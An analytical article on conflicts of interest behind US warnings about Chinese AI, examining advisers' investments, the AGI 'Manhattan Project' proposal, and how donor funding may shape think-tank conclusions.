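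Asking for regulation can also serve a company's interests. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, and government tests may reassure customers. Even warning that AI is dangerously powerful advertises its power. A request for rules is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than it appears, unless the company asks for something specific that would burden it more than its rivals.

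Self-interest explains the companies' positions better when it takes into account what each one sells. They all describe China as formidable, but each draws a conclusion that suits its business. Nvidia cites China's strength to argue for selling chips there. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips, cites it to argue for tighter controls on those sales. OpenAI and the Meta-funded group cite it to argue against state laws.

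But Anthropic's warnings may match its interests without being motivated by them. Transformer recounts that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace of progress alarmed them, so they were worried about powerful AI before they had a company to protect.

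## Which advisers and officials had a financial stake in their warnings?

Eric Schmidt, Jacob Helberg and David Sacks all had money in technology companies while holding government roles that dealt with AI or China. Alexandr Wang was running a defence contractor when he told Donald Trump that America must win "the AI War", and Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing an essay about the danger from China. These stakes are well documented, but there is much less evidence that money changed what any of the five men said, or that their warnings caused the policies that followed.

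Conflict-of-interest law covers only some of the people who gave these warnings. Part-time advisers to the US government usually count as "special government employees". The Office of Senator Warren (2022) summarised the rules for them in a letter to the defense secretary. They must report their financial interests and sign a statement that disqualifies them from matters affecting those interests. Taking part anyway can be a crime, but only if the work concerns a "particular matter", such as a contract. General advice to spend more on AI may be too broad to count, so an adviser could obey the law and still profit if the government takes the advice. Wang and Aschenbrenner held no office, so these rules didn't apply to them.

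### Eric Schmidt

Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and then the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to recommend AI policy. Winters (2022) points out in *Playing Both Sides* that the commission's members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which all compete for defence contracts. Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, a privacy group that sued the commission for its records.

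The commission published its final report in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications". Later that month, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told Congress in *Joint Written Testimony* that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade (by 2031) if trends did not change.

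The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, which implies a starting point of about $1 billion in 2021. The commission's *Foundations of Future Defense* also called for the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, up from about $1.5 billion. Schmidt and Work expected "hundreds of billions" in federal spending in the following years, including on chip factories and digital infrastructure.

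Schmidt had invested in companies that could receive some of this money. Warren's letter cites an investigation by the news site Protocol, which found that he and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. His venture capital firm, Innovation Endeavors, backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force chose for contracts worth up to $950 million, though that figure doesn't show what Rebellion was paid. Innovation Endeavors also backed Duality Technologies, which won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Schmidt chaired the commission. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* repeats a count of at least 57 AI investments by funds that he runs or has a stake in, though he may not choose what all of them buy.

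Schmidt disclosed his finances to the government. According to Winters, his disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than the other commissioners', but the government withheld all of it when EPIC asked for a copy. Ethics officials, but not the public, could therefore check his investments against his work. The commission also kept its meetings and records closed until a court ordered it to open them.

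Some of the commission's proposals became policy. The Senate's version of a later defence bill included $75 million to carry them out, and the commission claimed on Twitter to have inspired hundreds of bills. Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* credits Schmidt and his associates with a major role in shaping the law that subsidises American chipmaking, and argues that the law could benefit his investments. His influence is harder to establish than the possible benefit, because Congress had other reasons to act, such as a chip shortage that had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion.

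Warren asked the Pentagon whether Schmidt had received any ethics waivers and whether it had required any advisers to stay out of matters that affected their investments. She based her questions on press reports, and her letter doesn't establish that he broke a rule.

In 2021 Schmidt co-founded a private successor to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Fortune (2025) reports that he remained its chair and main funder. The project hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including its executive director, and kept its focus on China. Because the project is private, it doesn't have to follow the open-meetings law that EPIC had used against the commission, so outsiders have fewer ways to find out how it reaches its conclusions.

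### Schmidt's money in China

Schmidt also had an indirect stake in Chinese AI. The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* cites tax filings showing that his family foundation put nearly $17 million into a fund in 2019, while he chaired the commission. The fund passes its money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm with many AI investments. Two years later, the commission's final report called Hillhouse a "$60 billion behemoth" and used it as an example of what the West had to compete with.

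The watchdog sees a conflict between Schmidt's warnings and his investments, but someone who thinks Chinese AI companies are strong has reason both to warn about them and to buy shares in them. The investment also weakens the theory that he exaggerated the threat for profit, because the tighter export controls and closer investment screening that his commission recommended could have hurt Hillhouse's companies. However, the investment is only weak evidence of his sincerity because it is small compared with his American holdings.

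The Tech Transparency Project also suggests that Chinese AI companies may be indirectly funding Schmidt's think tank, because the foundation that pays for it holds this investment. That seems exaggerated, since returns from a fund don't give the companies in it any say over what the think tank publishes.

According to emails the group obtained, an employee of Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's private venture, asked the commission's staff in September 2019 to suggest people Schmidt could meet in China "in a personal capacity". A research director replied that they would be happy to help. Special government employees may not use official staff time for private purposes, but the emails don't show how much work the staff did or whether the trip also served the commission. On that trip Schmidt told a former Chinese deputy foreign minister that the United States should treat China as a competitor, not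 an enemy. The Special Competitive Studies Project declined to comment on the findings, and Schmidt Futures did not respond.

### How much military AI spending grew

Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, about 31% a year. Civilian research budgets also started far below what the commission wanted.

| AI research | Commission's starting point | Commission's target | A later request |
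|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | About $1.5 billion a year | At least $8 billion a year | $1.8 billion for 2024 |
| Non-defence | About $1 billion in 2021 (implied) | $32 billion a year by 2026 | $1.7 billion for 2022 |

In the defence row, military AI spending grew by 20% from the commission's starting figure but by 125% from Transformer's figure for 2021. The commission's figure is almost twice as high, presumably because the two sources count different programmes. The commission warned that its estimate had large margins of error because the Pentagon's data were poor.

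By either count, the request for 2024 was less than a quarter of what Schmidt's commission had recommended. The increase followed the report, but it may have had other causes. The defense secretary was already warning about China's AI ambitions in 2019, and ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made governments more interested in AI.

### Alexandr Wang

Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepared data for AI developers and worked for the Pentagon. He told a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page linked to a letter with a five-point plan.

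Wang's spending claim is hard to believe if it includes private money. Transformer notes that Z.ai raised about $2 billion from investors in total, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. The claim may be true of government spending, but that would be weak evidence of which country's AI is better, because private companies build most of the leading models.

Scale's chief executive had a clear financial stake in his warning. The company had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, and a larger military AI budget would have given it more work to bid for. He was speaking as chief executive, so readers could see this interest without an ethics filing. That makes his signed advertisement easier to discount than the influencer videos about China that Build American AI sponsored.

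The policies Wang wanted gained support. The Pentagon asked for more AI money, and Michael Kratsios, a former managing director at Scale, took a senior technology post in the Trump administration. But Scale was one of many companies lobbying for military AI, and it had won the 2022 deal more than two years before the advertisement. Transformer's account contains no reply from Wang. In his defence, he may have believed what he said, since someone who thinks AI will decide wars has a reason to sell it to his own country's military.

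### David Sacks

Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. His estimate that China was only months behind was more accurate than most. He used the competition with China to argue for less regulation at home and for selling American technology abroad. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips.

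Transformer lists Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI among Sacks's investments. In 2025 the White House gave him ethics waivers for his work on cryptocurrency and AI. Such waivers let an official work on matters in which he has a financial interest if the government judges that interest too small to affect his service. Sacks also sold many holdings when he took the job, so he may not have held all of these investments while in office.

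The administration adopted much of what Sacks wanted. It revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day, discouraged state regulation and later let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China. Lighter regulation would help all four companies on Transformer's list, but chip exports might not, because Meta, Amazon and xAI buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips and would compete with Chinese customers for them. His investments therefore explain his views on regulation better than his views on exports, which suited Nvidia. Sacks denies that he had a conflict of interest and says he followed the ethics rules.

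### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize its importance, and that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as writing that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He wanted the United States to spend a trillion dollars on computing power and energy.

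He was more careful about China than this summary suggests. He called it a formidable adversary "if and when" the party mobilised, which was a forecast rather than a description of 2024. He also wanted to offer Beijing a deal once America was clearly winning, with a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

Soon after "Situational Awareness" came out, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund with the same name, Situational Awareness LP. Transformer puts its assets at over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres, which he had urged the country to build.

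The fund is good evidence that he believes AI will need enormous amounts of computing power, because he stands to lose money if it doesn't. It is much weaker evidence that he fears China, since data centres can make money whatever Beijing does. The essay was widely read in Washington, but nobody has traced a particular policy to it. Transformer quotes no response from him about the fund.

### Jacob Helberg and the AGI "Manhattan Project"

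Five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that reports to Congress every year, proposed a government programme to reach AGI first. Helberg was a member of the commission from 2022 to 2024 and also a senior adviser to Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software and AI to armed forces.

The commission's top recommendation, made on 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. That day Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power (Martina and Tong 2024).

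Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, is the best-known critique. Lovely searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. The report mentions AGI only a few times, always in the sections that recommend the American programme. It describes China as wanting to lead the world in AI, but a country can want a large AI industry without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything.

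Lovely also found basic technical errors. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and calls OpenAI a "closed model" when it is a company. In a single sentence, it defines AGI both as AI that is at least as good as people at all mental tasks and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different goals, and Congress would need to know which one it was funding. The errors suggest that few people with technical knowledge checked the text, though they don't prove that the commission was wrong about China.

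Lovely also cites the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set a target of a trillion yuan for the industry by 2030. He converts this to about $190 billion in 2024 dollars. One forecast for 2030 was $155 billion for China's AI market and $224 billion for America's, so the government was aiming for not much more than analysts expected. This is a fair point about the plan, but the government wrote it before ChatGPT and could have changed its aims by 2024.

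Helberg did not answer Lovely's request for comment. His remark to Reuters about being first is a partial defence, because it doesn't depend on what China is doing. If AGI would transform the balance of power, the United States might want it first even if nobody else were trying. But a country with no rival can take more time over safety. The commission used the word "racing", and how fast the United States should go depends a great deal on whether China is racing.

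### What Helberg owned

Helberg had a documented stake when he made the claim because he worked for Palantir, which Reuters mentioned next to his name. The commission called for partnerships between government and business, and Palantir, which already supplied the Pentagon, could expect to compete for some of that work. Earlier in 2024, Helberg had organised a conference in Washington for more than 100 technology executives and investors, including Karp. NYU's *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024) describes the conference's purpose as "drumming up more hawkishness" about China's progress in AI.

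Helberg's personal investments came to light when Trump nominated him as under secretary of state for economic affairs. Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reports that he planned to keep stakes in dozens of AI, defence and financial technology companies, including OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril. Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, counts hundreds of investments and says Helberg admitted to a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. These documents describe his holdings in May and June 2025, so they don't prove that he held each stake when the commission made its recommendation.

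The recommendation's effect on policy is unclear. The commission advises Congress and can't start a programme itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan adopted the language of a race, but it aimed to win mainly by spreading American technology around the world. Helberg's promotion isn't good evidence that his warning helped his career, because he was also a major donor to Trump's campaign.

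### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, argues that the race to AGI is largely an American story. In a passage from his chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that Amadori and colleagues quote, he explains that the winner would gain a permanent lead only if AI sped up AI research and the leader's advantage held or grew once it passed a certain point. He accepts that this could happen, but he objects to Americans' assumption that China believes it too and is acting on it.

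China's official plans mostly support him. An article in Transformer describes a government that treats AI like electricity, as something to spread through factories, offices and public services. The article draws heavily on a paper he co-wrote with its author and editor. China's five-year plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but only as something whose "development paths" the country will explore. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so some translations may sound more ambitious than the original.

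The spending figures are weaker evidence. Chinese developers have invested much less than American ones, but this is partly because they have less capital and can't buy enough advanced chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says it wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on computing power. If that is the reason, their restraint could end when chips become easier to get.

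Steve Hsu, who had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science, met investors, officials and researchers there in 2024. According to a comment by the writer Gwern, which Lovely reprinted, Hsu found no interest in an AI arms race, but a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up later. This is more persuasive coming from someone with Hsu's views, but it is one man's impression, reported second-hand, from before DeepSeek's R1 made AI a source of national pride.

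The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that companies can race without the government. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Executives have reasons to sound ambitious, especially to investors, but American executives do too, and few people doubt that OpenAI and Google are racing.

The evidence therefore supports Helberg's claim if he meant that some Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. It doesn't support the claim that the Chinese state was running a crash programme, which a comparison with the Manhattan Project implies. Two years later, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". It argues that Washington should avoid provoking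 China into such a race, and an American programme could do that.

Gwern asks what the United States would do if it won the race to AGI. Suppose it got there a year before China and announced it. Beijing would then have strong reason to begin a real crash programme, and Washington would have a year to sabotage that programme, negotiate or enjoy the economic growth. People who want a race should be able to say which they would choose. Aschenbrenner would negotiate from strength, but Beijing might not accept the terms.

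Not everyone from the technology industry promotes the idea of a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz who became a White House AI adviser, called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His view could also suit investors, because people who don't expect AGI soon have less reason to restrict AI companies or chip exports.

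### The case for advisers with money at stake

Governments appoint people like Schmidt because most of the people who know how to build advanced AI work for private companies. Schmidt and his colleagues testified that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies were short of digital talent, and that this was the greatest obstacle to their being ready for AI by 2025. A commission without anyone from industry would have fewer conflicts of interest, but it might also make more mistakes like the reference to "ChatGPT-3".

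People also tend to invest in what they already believe. Someone who expects AI to transform the world will probably buy AI shares and warn the government to prepare for it. That belief would then explain both the investment and the warning, so the investment does not prove bad faith. But an investor who later begins to doubt the warning has a financial reason to ignore those doubts.

Parts of the advice are hard to explain by profit. Schmidt's commission wanted talks with competitors about how AI affects crises, and a clear public commitment that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. It also wanted easier immigration for skilled workers, though this would help technology companies as well as the country.

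The argument from expertise is particularly limited for claims about China, because running Google or Scale teaches a person a lot about AI but not much about what the Chinese leadership intends. The commissions needed people who could explain how the technology works, as well as people who read Chinese policy documents and could tell them whether Beijing was pursuing AGI. Industry experts could have answered questions about the technology without leading the work on China's intentions or recommending how much the government should spend.

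Warren's anti-corruption bill proposes a less drastic change. It would make agencies publish ethics information about advisory committee members, including the subjects from which they have recused themselves, and would hold special government employees to the same ethics laws as other federal staff. Under such a rule, readers of the 2021 report could have seen its chairman's interests when he asked Congress for the money.

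## Does funding change what think tanks conclude?

Funding changes some of what think tanks publish. Donors have commented on drafts, and analysts have admitted to avoiding subjects that might upset a funder. But nobody seems to have measured how much funding changes what American think tanks conclude about Chinese AI. Most of the evidence also doesn't show whether donors buy opinions or support people who already agree with them. Eric Schmidt had to show his investments to ethics officials, but think tanks don't have to tell the public who their donors are, so even the sums are uncertain.

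### Who pays for the research

Defence contractors, chip companies, AI developers, governments and foundations all have reasons to pay for research on Chinese AI, but their interests conflict. A contractor may sell more if Washington sees Chinese AI as a military threat. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, and Anthropic wants the government to block those sales. Foundations usually have nothing to sell, but they often want a particular policy.

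The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, has built a database from the donor lists that other think tanks publish. Its *Big Ideas and Big Money* gives totals for 50 leading American think tanks from 2019 to 2023, and its *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) for 75 in 2024.

| | 2019–2023 (50 think tanks) | 2024 (75 think tanks) |
|---|---|---|
| From foreign governments | Over $110 million | Over $25 million |
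| From large Pentagon contractors | Over $34.7 million | Over $7 million |
| Think tanks that disclose no donors | 18 (36%) | 30 (40%) |

The dollar figures are minimums because many think tanks report gifts in ranges, and Quincy counts only the bottom of each range. Contractors gave about $7 million a year in both periods, even though the later list is longer, so the totals don't show that their giving grew. The longer list could also explain the rise in secrecy.

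The US government gave the 50 think tanks at least $1.49 billion from 2019 to 2023. More than $1.4 billion of that went to the RAND Corporation, which runs research centres for the government and refuses money from companies whose main business is supplying the military.

The Atlantic Council received the most from contractors in those years ($10.2 million), followed by the Center for a New American Security, or CNAS ($6.6 million), and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, or CSIS ($4.1 million). CSIS was one of the sources for Nvidia's report on Huawei. A large gift can still be a small part of a budget. Brookings answers criticism of its foreign funding by saying that foreign governments typically provide less than 5% of its support. Quincy's figures are consistent with this. They show Brookings receiving about $3.4 million a year from foreign governments, and its revenue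 exceeded $94 million in a recent year.

The database has no category for chip or AI companies, and includes IBM and Palantir only because of their work for the Pentagon or intelligence agencies. This is a serious gap, because Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have more at stake in export controls than a missile maker. Readers can look for these companies in the donor lists of CSIS, CNAS and the Hudson Institute, which score four out of five on Quincy's transparency scale, but 30 think tanks disclose no donors.

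The Quincy Institute also has a position to defend, since it wants a foreign policy of military restraint. In its *Overview*, its emeritus chairman complains of "growing calls for a full-fledged Cold War with China". According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), individuals provide 68% of its money and foundations 32%, with nothing from weapons contractors or governments. SourceWatch's *Quincy Institute* names its founding donors as George Soros's Open Society Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation, which gave half a million dollars each.

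Quincy chose to track the donors that it thinks make American policy too warlike, and it left out foundations, including those that fund Quincy itself. In its earlier report, Quincy cautioned that none of the data implies causation. In a 2026 press release, it was less careful and suggested that the funding "might explain" why so many think tanks supported war with Iran. The dollar figures are more reliable than this explanation because they come from the think tanks' own donor lists.

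### Open Philanthropy and Anthropic

One of the largest donors to AI policy research is therefore missing from Quincy's totals. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, puts its total giving at $7 billion. It has ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. It began funding work on the dangers of advanced AI long before most people took them seriously.

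Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* grant record lists $55 million in January 2019 to start the centre (CSET). Another $42 million followed in 2021. The two grants total almost three times the minimum total that large contractors gave to all 50 think tanks in Quincy's first study. CSET's other donors have given much less. For example, the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page records a gift of $275,000 in 2024.

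Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) describes two more grants, both made to RAND in the spring of 2023. One gave $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI, and the other $10 million for research on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. By late 2023, Horizon fellows were working for several senators drafting AI legislation.

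Open Philanthropy had close links to Anthropic at the time. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In September 2023, Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and later the head of RAND, joined a trust that helps govern Anthropic.

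The people and organisations involved denied that these links affected their work. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that it was "misguided" to think that its funders or grantees were after money, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz said he would put any return on his investment back into philanthropy. RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its results and that it had checked Matheny's seat on the trust for conflicts of interest. CSET said it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations.

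Under his promise, Moskovitz would not profit personally, but his foundation would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. That interest may soon grow. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June and that its seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of two main channels for donations from the new AI fortunes. TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has basically no idea how much its donors will give.

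Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff to disclose personal ties and investments related to their grants. It can require them to step aside, and it bans them from trading in certain companies. These rules are sensible for individuals, but they can't do much about an interest that the whole organisation shares. If most of its future money came from shares in one AI company, a staff member who stepped aside would be replaced by a colleague with the same conflict.

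What this donor would want to hear about China is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes effective altruists as allies of national security hawks on export controls. But people who fear advanced AI also have reason to play down a race with China, because a race makes it harder to slow AI development. Grantees have a clearer financial reason to describe AI as very powerful than to describe China as strong or weak.

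Open Philanthropy has also funded Epoch AI and 80,000 Hours. Their estimates of China's lag are close to those of CAISI, a government body, so this funding probably doesn't explain their estimates.

### Four routes from money to conclusions

A donor can influence research without asking anyone to lie, and the least visible way is to choose the topic. A chip company could pay for ten accurate reports on Huawei's growth and none on smuggling, and a reader who saw only those reports would get a false picture. During the 1980s, NATO administrators withheld money for studies of nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow a nuclear war, because they didn't want to give the idea more attention.

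The choice of staff works in a similar way. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. But in its August 2022 description of the fellowship, Open Philanthropy said that it would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It added that it valued ideological diversity and didn't expect any particular worldview. A programme that doesn't screen for beliefs can still attract mostly people who share its funder's concerns.

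A think tank can censor itself without any action by the donor. After Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, staff at the Center for American Progress drafted a statement that called for consequences for Saudi Arabia. After an internal email exchange, they removed that demand and asked only for "additional steps to reassess" the relationship. The centre had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the United Arab Emirates, a Saudi ally. Outsiders can't tell whether staff had the money in mind or thought the softer wording wiser.

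Direct editing is the easiest form of influence to document when emails leak. The Atlantic Council let the Emirati ambassador comment on a draft report about Iran. The author accepted some of his smaller changes but kept her main argument. According to a New York Times investigation that Quincy cites, the Hudson Institute regularly briefed a defence contractor on research the contractor had funded and let it suggest revisions to early drafts.

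In 2016 the United Arab Emirates paid CNAS $250,000 for a private study of an agreement that hindered its purchase of armed drones. CNAS's chief executive sent the ambassador the proposal and asked whether it was what he "had in mind". According to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in Quincy's magazine Responsible Statecraft, CNAS then published a report suggesting that American reluctance to sell drones drives customers to China, citing the Emirates as an example.

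Nvidia later made the same argument about chips. The argument might well have been right about drones, since the Emirates could buy them from China. But readers of the public report would have wanted to know that the Emirates, one of its examples, had paid for related work. In 2020 Washington announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones, though the timing doesn't show that the report helped.

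### The study of nuclear policy

Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, who research nuclear weapons at Sciences Po in Paris, studied these effects in *No such thing as a free donation?*. They took the top 40 think tanks in foreign policy and the top 40 in defence from a 2017 international ranking, which came to 53 because the lists overlapped. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one that worked mainly on corruption, which left 45.

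They searched the donor lists for companies that make or maintain nuclear weapons and for 39 governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They report that all 45 think tanks had money from at least one of these sources. Companies had given to 58% of them and governments to 91%. (With the 56% that took money from both, these figures cover 42 think tanks. The other three may be among the nine that belong to governments or have formal links to them.)

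This result is less striking than it sounds. The 39 governments include every NATO member, plus Japan and Australia, so almost any Western think tank with a government grant would count. The result also leaves no unfunded group for comparison. The donor lists show that funding from interested parties is widespread, but they can't show how it affects what think tanks conclude.

Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank analysts and four grant managers in 2020 and 2021. All but one or two of the analysts admitted they had censored themselves. When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one answered "all the time". Direct censorship was rarer. One researcher resigned after a director cancelled a project and blamed pressure from its main funder. Another had worked at a think tank that closed when a government withdrew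 its funding, and believed the government did so because the staff had questioned nuclear deterrence.

Some of the grant managers confirmed the pressure. One, who worked for a weapons company, hoped its grants would make recipients hesitate to contradict its interests. This is stronger evidence than a donor list because it comes from someone who gave out the money and had no obvious reason to make the company look bad.

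Still, nine analysts is a very small sample. Egeland and Pelopidas found some of them through other interviewees, and people who left a think tank in anger may be more willing to talk than those who stayed. They acknowledge that the sample wasn't representative and claim only to have made their hypothesis more plausible. They also have a stake in the argument, because their own programme refuses money from nuclear stakeholders, as they disclose in an article about the study. They left funding from pro-disarmament donors for later research because they thought it tiny by comparison.

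Their interviews do suggest what to look for in AI research. One analyst felt safer because the main funder couldn't easily withdraw its money. Another thought that having several donors gave a think tank more freedom, while a third said that conflicting donors pushed analysts towards bland compromises. CSET's large, multi-year grant should have protected its staff from short-term pressure, but relying almost entirely on one donor should also have made them think about renewal.

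### Think tanks and the war in Ukraine

Freeman tried to connect funding with opinions more directly in the Quincy Institute's *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*. He examined 33 leading foreign policy think tanks and found donor information for 27, of which 21 took money from the Pentagon or its contractors. He then counted how often three large newspapers mentioned each think tank between March 2022 and January 2023 in connection with American arms and the war in Ukraine.

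Think tanks with defence money received 1,064 of the 1,247 mentions, or 85%, and those without it received 147. Freeman concludes that the newspapers cited the first group more than seven times as often as the second. But the first group was three and a half times as large. Think tanks with defence money averaged about 51 mentions each and those without it averaged about 25, a ratio of roughly two to one.

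The result also depends on how the study classifies a few organisations. Human Rights Watch alone accounted for 118 of the 147 mentions in the group without defence money. The study counts the Carnegie Endowment as a recipient of defence money, though contractors provide less than 1% of its funding. Moving Carnegie's 109 mentions to the other group would lower the ratio from seven to less than four.

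Freeman also read the ten most recent publications on Ukraine from each of the leading think tanks. Those with substantial defence funding tended to support more American weapons, while those with little or none wrote more about Russian politics, war crimes or diplomacy. He doesn't say that anyone judged the texts without knowing who had published them, so his expectations could have affected his reading. Human Rights Watch would also write about war crimes whoever funded it, because reporting on them is part of its mission.

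Freeman criticised a CSIS report on American weapons stocks for not naming the think tank's defence donors. CSIS replied that it has many funders and that its scholars' conclusions "are theirs alone". It lists donors on its website but names them in a report only if they paid for that report specifically. Freeman says the study shows a correlation and doesn't necessarily establish a cause. He also mentions an obvious innocent explanation, that many people supported arming Ukraine because they wanted to protect Ukrainians.

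### Buying opinions or choosing allies

The correlation Freeman found would appear whether donors changed people's minds or funded people who already agreed with them. Suppose there are 40 think tanks and a weapons company funds 20 of them. The table shows how many of the 20 funded and 20 unfunded think tanks call for higher defence spending.

| | Funded, before | Funded, after | Unfunded, before | Unfunded, after |
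|---|---|---|---|---|
| The donor changes minds | 10 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| The donor chooses allies | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |

A researcher who looks only at the "after" columns sees 16 against 10 in both cases. The earlier figures are what separate them. The standard method is to subtract the change in the unfunded group from the change in the funded group:

effect of the money = (funded after − funded before) − (unfunded after − unfunded before).

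This gives six think tanks in the first case and none in the second. Subtracting the unfunded group's change removes the influence of events that affect everyone, such as the release of DeepSeek's R1.

The method can still mislead if donors notice which think tanks are already changing their minds and then fund them. It works best when the money starts or stops for reasons unrelated to a think tank's opinions. The Heritage Foundation may have decided to refuse defence money because its views had already changed. The MacArthur Foundation's 2021 decision to stop funding nuclear policy work would make a better test, because it applied to the whole field. A donor could also run a lottery among applicants of similar quality, though few would want to.

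If Anthropic and OpenAI shares make the companies' founders and staff much richer, donations to think tanks could rise for reasons unrelated to what any think tank believes about China. That would give researchers a rare chance to test whether funding changes conclusions. They could record now what each think tank argues about export controls and how far China lags in AI, then compare it with what it argues a few years after the money arrives. Readers who don't know which think tank wrote a report should judge its position. Following individual scholars would also show whether people changed their minds or the think tanks hired different people.

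Even this design would not work for an organisation that a donor created, such as CSET, which has no record from before its founding grant. RAND is an easier case because it existed for decades before Open Philanthropy's grants. In April 2023, the month of the first grant, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a proposal to license advanced AI, though he stressed that it was not a RAND report. But Politico describes Alstott as a well-known effective altruist, so he probably held such views already. The timing fits better with a donor funding people who already agree with it than with a grant changing their views.

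Funding experts who already agree with the donor still affects public debate. If donors with similar views pay for most of the research, the experts they favour will have more staff, publish more reports and appear more often in the news, even if every expert is sincere. A reader may then mistake ten reports for ten independent judgements. Egeland and Pelopidas think this filtering matters more than censorship.

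### What drug trials show

Researchers have measured the effect of sponsorship much better in medicine than in foreign policy. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

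At these ratios, if 50 of 100 independent studies favour a treatment, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies will report favourable results and 67 will draw favourable conclusions. A sponsored study still has some value, since many independent studies also favour the treatment. But its conclusion deserves more suspicion than its data, because the review also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones.

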